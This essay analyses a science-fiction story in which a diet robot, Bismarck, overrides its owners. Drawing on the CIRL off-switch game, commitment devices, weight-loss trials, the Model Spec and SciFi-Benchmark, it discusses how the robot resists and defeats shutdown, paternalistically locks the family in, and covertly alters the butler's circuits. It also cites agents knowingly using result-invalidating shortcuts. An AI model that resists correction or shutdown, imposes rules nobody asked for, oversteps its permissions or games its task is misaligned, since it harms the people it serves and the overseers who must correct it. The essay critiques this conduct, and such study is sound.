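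Astral Codex Ten takes no side but says the disagreement depends on whether the AI can end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that nobody can correct. Two of the technical papers suggest it can. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves admit that a robot with other ways of learning might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide.

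Russell's reply therefore works only if the designers have left the right answer among the possibilities the robot considers. Bismarck's reducing monitors store only weights, so the robot has nowhere to record that Sam would rather be a little fat and have lunch with his friends.

### Robinson switches it back on

Bismarck does get switched off despite its precautions. It destroys Robinson's card, but he calls by chance anyway, and its shield doesn't stop his tool, which works from a distance. With the robot frozen and the privacy field neutralized, everyone could leave.

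Robinson has seen the state of the obedience filters, so he knows this robot will not take orders. But he thinks he has found a way to build "self-willed robots", and he would love to see this one running. He wonders whether one of its feedback loops is really negative, meaning self-correcting, like a thermostat. The family and Clyde shout "No!", but he has already squeezed the trigger.

By the time Robinson runs for the door, the field is back on, and Bismarck has crushed both his tool and the spare in his toolbox.

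Robinson's curiosity is understandable, but he could have satisfied it in a workshop, after repairing the filters or at least getting the Carmichaels out of the house. The off-switch game does not model this kind of mistake, because it assumes that the person at the switch is also the person who benefits from the robot. Robinson stands to gain a scientific discovery if the robot runs, while the Carmichaels have to live on its diet.

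## Whether a robot should hold people to a diet they no longer want

Sam Carmichael exercises now and then, to little effect, and has never kept to a strict diet for long, so he buys the robot to keep him on one. The 2,995 credits would be wasted if it served him lemon pie whenever he asked, so he has paid for some resistance to his own later wishes. But he never tells the robot how much resistance he wants, and it never asks him.

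### Before the accident: pie, gin and a long lunch

On the first morning, the robot hands Sam a printed lunch menu of fruit juice, salad, one hard-boiled egg and black coffee, and asks him to follow it, as a human dietitian might. It can't make him, but Sam obeys for two days.

The robot's interference is easiest to defend when it keeps Sam from eating pie, because it is holding him to a rule he has only just announced. After dinner on the first day, Sam forbids Joey to have any pie, since he sees no sense in paying for a dietary robot if the boy is going to cheat. Ethel protests, Sam starts thinking about lemon pie, and within a minute or so he decides to have some with Joey. The robot then appears and tells him that pie would be "most unfortunate". Sam gives it no order, so it doesn't disobey him, but it is seven feet tall and standing between him and the kitchen, and he gives up.

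Bismarck's treatment of Clyde, the butler, is much harder to defend. The schedule only makes Sam wait until the next day, a Thursday, for his Martini. But to enforce this mild rule, Bismarck has altered Clyde's circuits without telling anyone, and Sam finds out when he reaches for a glass that isn't there. When Sam directly orders Clyde to mix the drink, Clyde can't obey or refuse, and staggers about clutching his chest panel until Sam takes the order back. Bismarck could have enforced the same rule by putting a timer on the liquor cabinet, which wouldn't have put Clyde at risk of being destroyed.

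On the third day, Sam throws away the menu and eats a six-course lunch with cocktails. That evening he sends Joey for the instruction manual so they can reprogram the robot. Both decisions go against the diet, but the lunch looks like a lapse and the reprogramming looks like a change of mind. Sam is still full when he calls for the manual, so he isn't acting out of hunger. He has also seen what three days of the diet have done to his family, and he explains to the robot that they overestimated their capacity for losing weight.

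A good diet robot would resist a lapse but accept a change of mind. One crude way to tell them apart is to delay every change to the program until the next morning. Sam would miss his slice of pie, but he would have his new program the next day. Bismarck comes fairly close to this before the accident, when it pleads with Sam and then gives way. Afterward, it cites the lunch as a violation and locks the doors.

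### Ulysses gave better instructions

Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement by which people restrict their own later choices. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about such arrangements in a series of essays on what he called self-command. He treated the person who sets an alarm clock at night and the one who turns it off in the morning almost as two people with opposed interests, and the first can win by putting the clock across the room.

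Schelling also explained why a plain resolution is weak. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so people can always release themselves from promises they make to themselves, as Sam does with the pie. A dieter who wants a firmer promise needs another person or a machine to hold them to it.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster takes his model case of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them beforehand to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. Elster says people bind themselves when they do something now that makes a later decision more likely. The first step must set off some process in the outside world and be easier than the later decision would be without it. Sam's purchase meets both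 conditions. It puts a robot in charge of his diet, and spending ten minutes in a robot shop is much easier than giving up plum tarts for three months without the robot's help.

But Sam left out most of what made the arrangement on the ship safe.

| | Ulysses | Sam, before the accident | Sam, after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Staying at the mast | The family's weight, by any means the robot chooses | The same, plus Sam's job, his bank and the front door |
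| When it ends | When the ship is out of earshot | At the target weights | Never |
| Who can end it early | The crew | Sam | Nobody in the family |
| What he said about changing his mind | Ignore me | Nothing to the robot | He orders it to shut off |

The last row matters most. Ulysses told the crew in advance to disregard his pleas, so they were obeying him when they kept him tied up. Sam gave no such instruction. On the first night of the diet, he told his family that they could always readjust the programming. Sam never wished to be overruled, so Bismarck is not carrying out an earlier wish of his when it later announces that "obedience must be enforced".

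Even an explicit instruction wouldn't settle every case. Schelling discussed a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to withhold anesthetic during childbirth and then demands it in labor. He didn't think the earlier request should automatically override the later one. She may have learned something about the pain that she couldn't have known before. Ulysses learns nothing from the Sirens' song that would make drowning a better idea, but Sam, who had expected the robot to make dieting effortless, learns from three days of toast that it doesn't.

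### Who agreed to the diet?

Ulysses tied up only himself. Sam bought the robot for a family of four and told the other three when he got home.

At least some of the family are willing to diet. Myra had talked endlessly about her need to, and the story describes the target weights as what the four of them "proposed to weigh", so Sam may have consulted everyone. After a day of the diet, Ethel says she doesn't object to losing weight, only to being tyrannized in her own home. She accepts the goal but not the method, and by the third day Sam probably feels the same way.

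Joey has the best grounds for complaint. He gives his father, Sam, a sour look on being included in the plan. At six feet one and 189 pounds, he has a body mass index of 24.9, just inside the normal range for an adult, though the cutoff on growth charts for sixteen-year-old boys is a little lower. Parents can reasonably keep a sixteen-year-old away from the pie, but they don't have the authority to impose a diet without a lower limit, and Sam couldn't have given valid consent to one on Joey's behalf.

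In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that political constitutions, which he had once compared to Ulysses' ropes, often serve to bind other people. The robot also binds other people, since until Friday evening Sam can have it reprogrammed whenever he likes, while his wife and children have to persuade him first.

### Dieters who bet their own money

Researchers have tested a gentler kind of commitment device on real dieters. *Financial Incentive–Based Approaches for Weight Loss*, published by Volpp, John and colleagues in *JAMA* in December 2008, describes a trial that randomly assigned 57 obese patients, nearly all of them men, to three groups of 19. Everyone's goal was to lose a pound a week for 16 weeks, about the pace Sam planned. The control group had only monthly weigh-ins. A second group also entered a daily lottery that paid only people who were on target.

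The third group signed deposit contracts. Each month they could stake up to $3 a day of their own money. The researchers matched the stake and added another $3 a day. A participant could collect up to $252 a month, but received nothing if they missed that month's target.

| | Average loss at 16 weeks | Share who lost 16 lb | Average net loss at about 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh-ins only | 3.9 lb | 10.5% | 4.4 lb |
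| Lottery | 13.1 lb | 52.6% | 9.2 lb |
| Deposit contract | 14.0 lb | 47.4% | 6.2 lb |

Both incentives worked while they lasted. About three months after the payments stopped, the deposit group had regained more than half the weight it had lost, and neither incentive group differed significantly from the control group.

The trial can't show whether the deposits worked because of the commitment or the cash. People with deposits could also win the researchers' money, and the lottery players, who risked none of their own money, did about as well. The estimates are also rough, with 19 people in each group.

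The contracts were also far less strict than Bismarck. Participants chose a new stake every month and could make it as small as a cent. Those who fell behind got a revised schedule so that they wouldn't have to crash diet, and those who got ahead could slow down. Sam reached his three-month target in nine days, and under these rules he would only have had to avoid gaining weight for the next 12 weeks.

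Results outside a research clinic are less impressive. In *Outcomes in a Program that Offers Financial Rewards for Weight Loss*, Cawley and Price found that employees in workplace programs who posted a refundable bond lost an average of 3.6 pounds in a year, while those who received quarterly rewards lost 1.4 pounds. These averages count dropouts as having lost nothing, and as many as 76.4 percent had dropped out by the end of the year. A more recent trial, *Financial incentive strategies for maintenance of weight loss*, enrolled 191 people who had already lost at least five kilograms and offered some of them lottery prizes or direct payments to keep it off. Those offered incentives did slightly better than the controls after six months, but the difference was not statistically significant.

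Deposits also raise a question of fairness. *Game of Stones*, a feasibility trial of incentives for men with obesity, notes that people on low incomes may not have the money to put down. It describes an alternative in which each person starts with a notional sum and secures or loses it depending on their results.

A family with a deposit contract could still eat the pie at any time and lose the money. Before the accident, Bismarck uses a similar penalty. It warns Sam that it will detect any forbidden food and cut the next meals to compensate, which leaves the choice with him.

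### What a robot could learn from watching Sam eat

A robot might avoid all this by working out what Sam really wants. The usual method is to observe people's choices and assume that they mostly choose what they prefer, but this quickly fails with dieters. A robot that saw Sam eat a six-course lunch would conclude that he wanted them and that the diet was a mistake.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for temptation. It assumes that people may discount the future hyperbolically, which in the simplest version means dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. Suppose pie is worth 10 to Sam when he eats it, and skipping it is worth 20, but the benefit arrives three days later. With the pie a week away, he compares

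10 / 8 = 1.25 for eating it with 20 / 11 ≈ 1.82 for skipping it,

and resolves to skip it. At the table, he compares 10 with 20 / 4 = 5, and eats it. His values haven't changed, only his distance from the pie.

The program analyzes the path a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets to find lunch. One walker, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, but passes a donut shop and goes in. Another, Beth, expects to be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program uses such paths to estimate what the walker likes and how prone she is to temptation. Sam, like Beth, was planning around temptation when he bought the robot.

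In one test, a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A simple count favors donuts, but the program calculated a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, because the single detour was best explained as an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so both results were close to even.

Evans and colleagues think a good system should keep this uncertainty, and it fits Sam's case well. His lunch could mean that he wants to be slim and gave in, or that he bought the robot under a false belief about what dieting would be like and now knows better. The program can represent both explanations, but three days of meals would not be enough to decide between them. If the robot were 59 percent sure that Sam wanted to stay on the diet, it would have good reason to ask him about it but very little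 reason to lock the front door.

### Robots that work as designed

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, July 1947), the robots' behavior can't be blamed on an accident like the dropped wrench. The robots, called humanoids, follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They interpret harm so broadly that they take over anything risky, leaving people with almost nothing to do. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to end war, and he made the directive impossible to change because he didn't trust people to leave it alone. When he tries to destroy the machine that controls them, he fails, and they operate on his brain to make him content.

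The humanoids would at least never let Sam waste away to 88 pounds, as the damaged Bismarck does. But a repairman could restore Bismarck to the bossy servant he was for the first three days, while nobody can repair the humanoids, because they aren't malfunctioning. Sledge had in effect made a commitment device with no end date for the entire human race, without consulting anyone.

### OpenAI's rules on paternalism

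OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faces a milder form of this problem as more and more people ask its software for advice. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a published description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the revised spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

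The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the lemon pie. OpenAI rejects models that follow instructions only literally. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but it should not act as though he had already made the decision it predicts.

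By this standard, a diet robot should remind Sam of the rule he has just given Joey, tell him how many calories the pie has, and then let him have it. The guidance also covers Bismarck's conduct after the accident, since it requires models to support correction and shutdown.

The Spec's chain of command is meant to resolve conflicts like Clyde's. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A butler that followed this ranking would put its owner's order above a fellow appliance's. Under the Spec, models should also control and communicate side effects, and the butler's near-incineration is a fair example of one. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users override this principle.

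A request like Ulysses's, to be held to a decision even if he later objects, is harder for these rules. If Sam had said at breakfast, "Don't give me pie tonight, whatever I say," a robot that refused him in the evening would be acting on a decision he had made, so the warning against acting on predictions wouldn't apply. Versions of the Spec from 2025 let a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same person, so Sam would get his pie and the robot couldn't hold him to his decision. An exception for requests like this seems reasonable if it is narrow, has an end date, and lets Sam cancel the request after a delay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases such as this one.

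In any case, OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### A quiz based on science fiction

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tried to measure how today's models would handle the dilemmas of fictional robots. They had a language model recall the key decisions made by machines in 824 works, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, including what the machine originally did. For a smaller set of questions, people voted on which answers were acceptable.

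The fictional machines' decisions matched the human votes only 21.2 percent of the time. A current model matched them 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent with written rules derived from the same kind of fiction. Under prompts designed to make the model misbehave, the rules raised the match rate from 23.3 to 92.3 percent. One of the sample rules would have helped Clyde, because it requires a robot with conflicting directives to ask a human for guidance.

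The low score for fiction is unsurprising because writers rarely tell stories about robots that make sensible decisions. The questions also depend on a language model's memory of the plots, which may be wrong. Even human reviewers have misremembered how Bismarck came to lock the doors.

The high score for real models is harder to interpret, because the models only had to choose answers, not act on them. One question puts the model in the place of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asks whether to let the surviving astronaut back into the ship. A model can answer correctly when it has no mission to complete and no astronaut interfering with it. In the BAITBENCH experiments, agents with a task to finish often recognized that a shortcut would make their result invalid but used it anyway.
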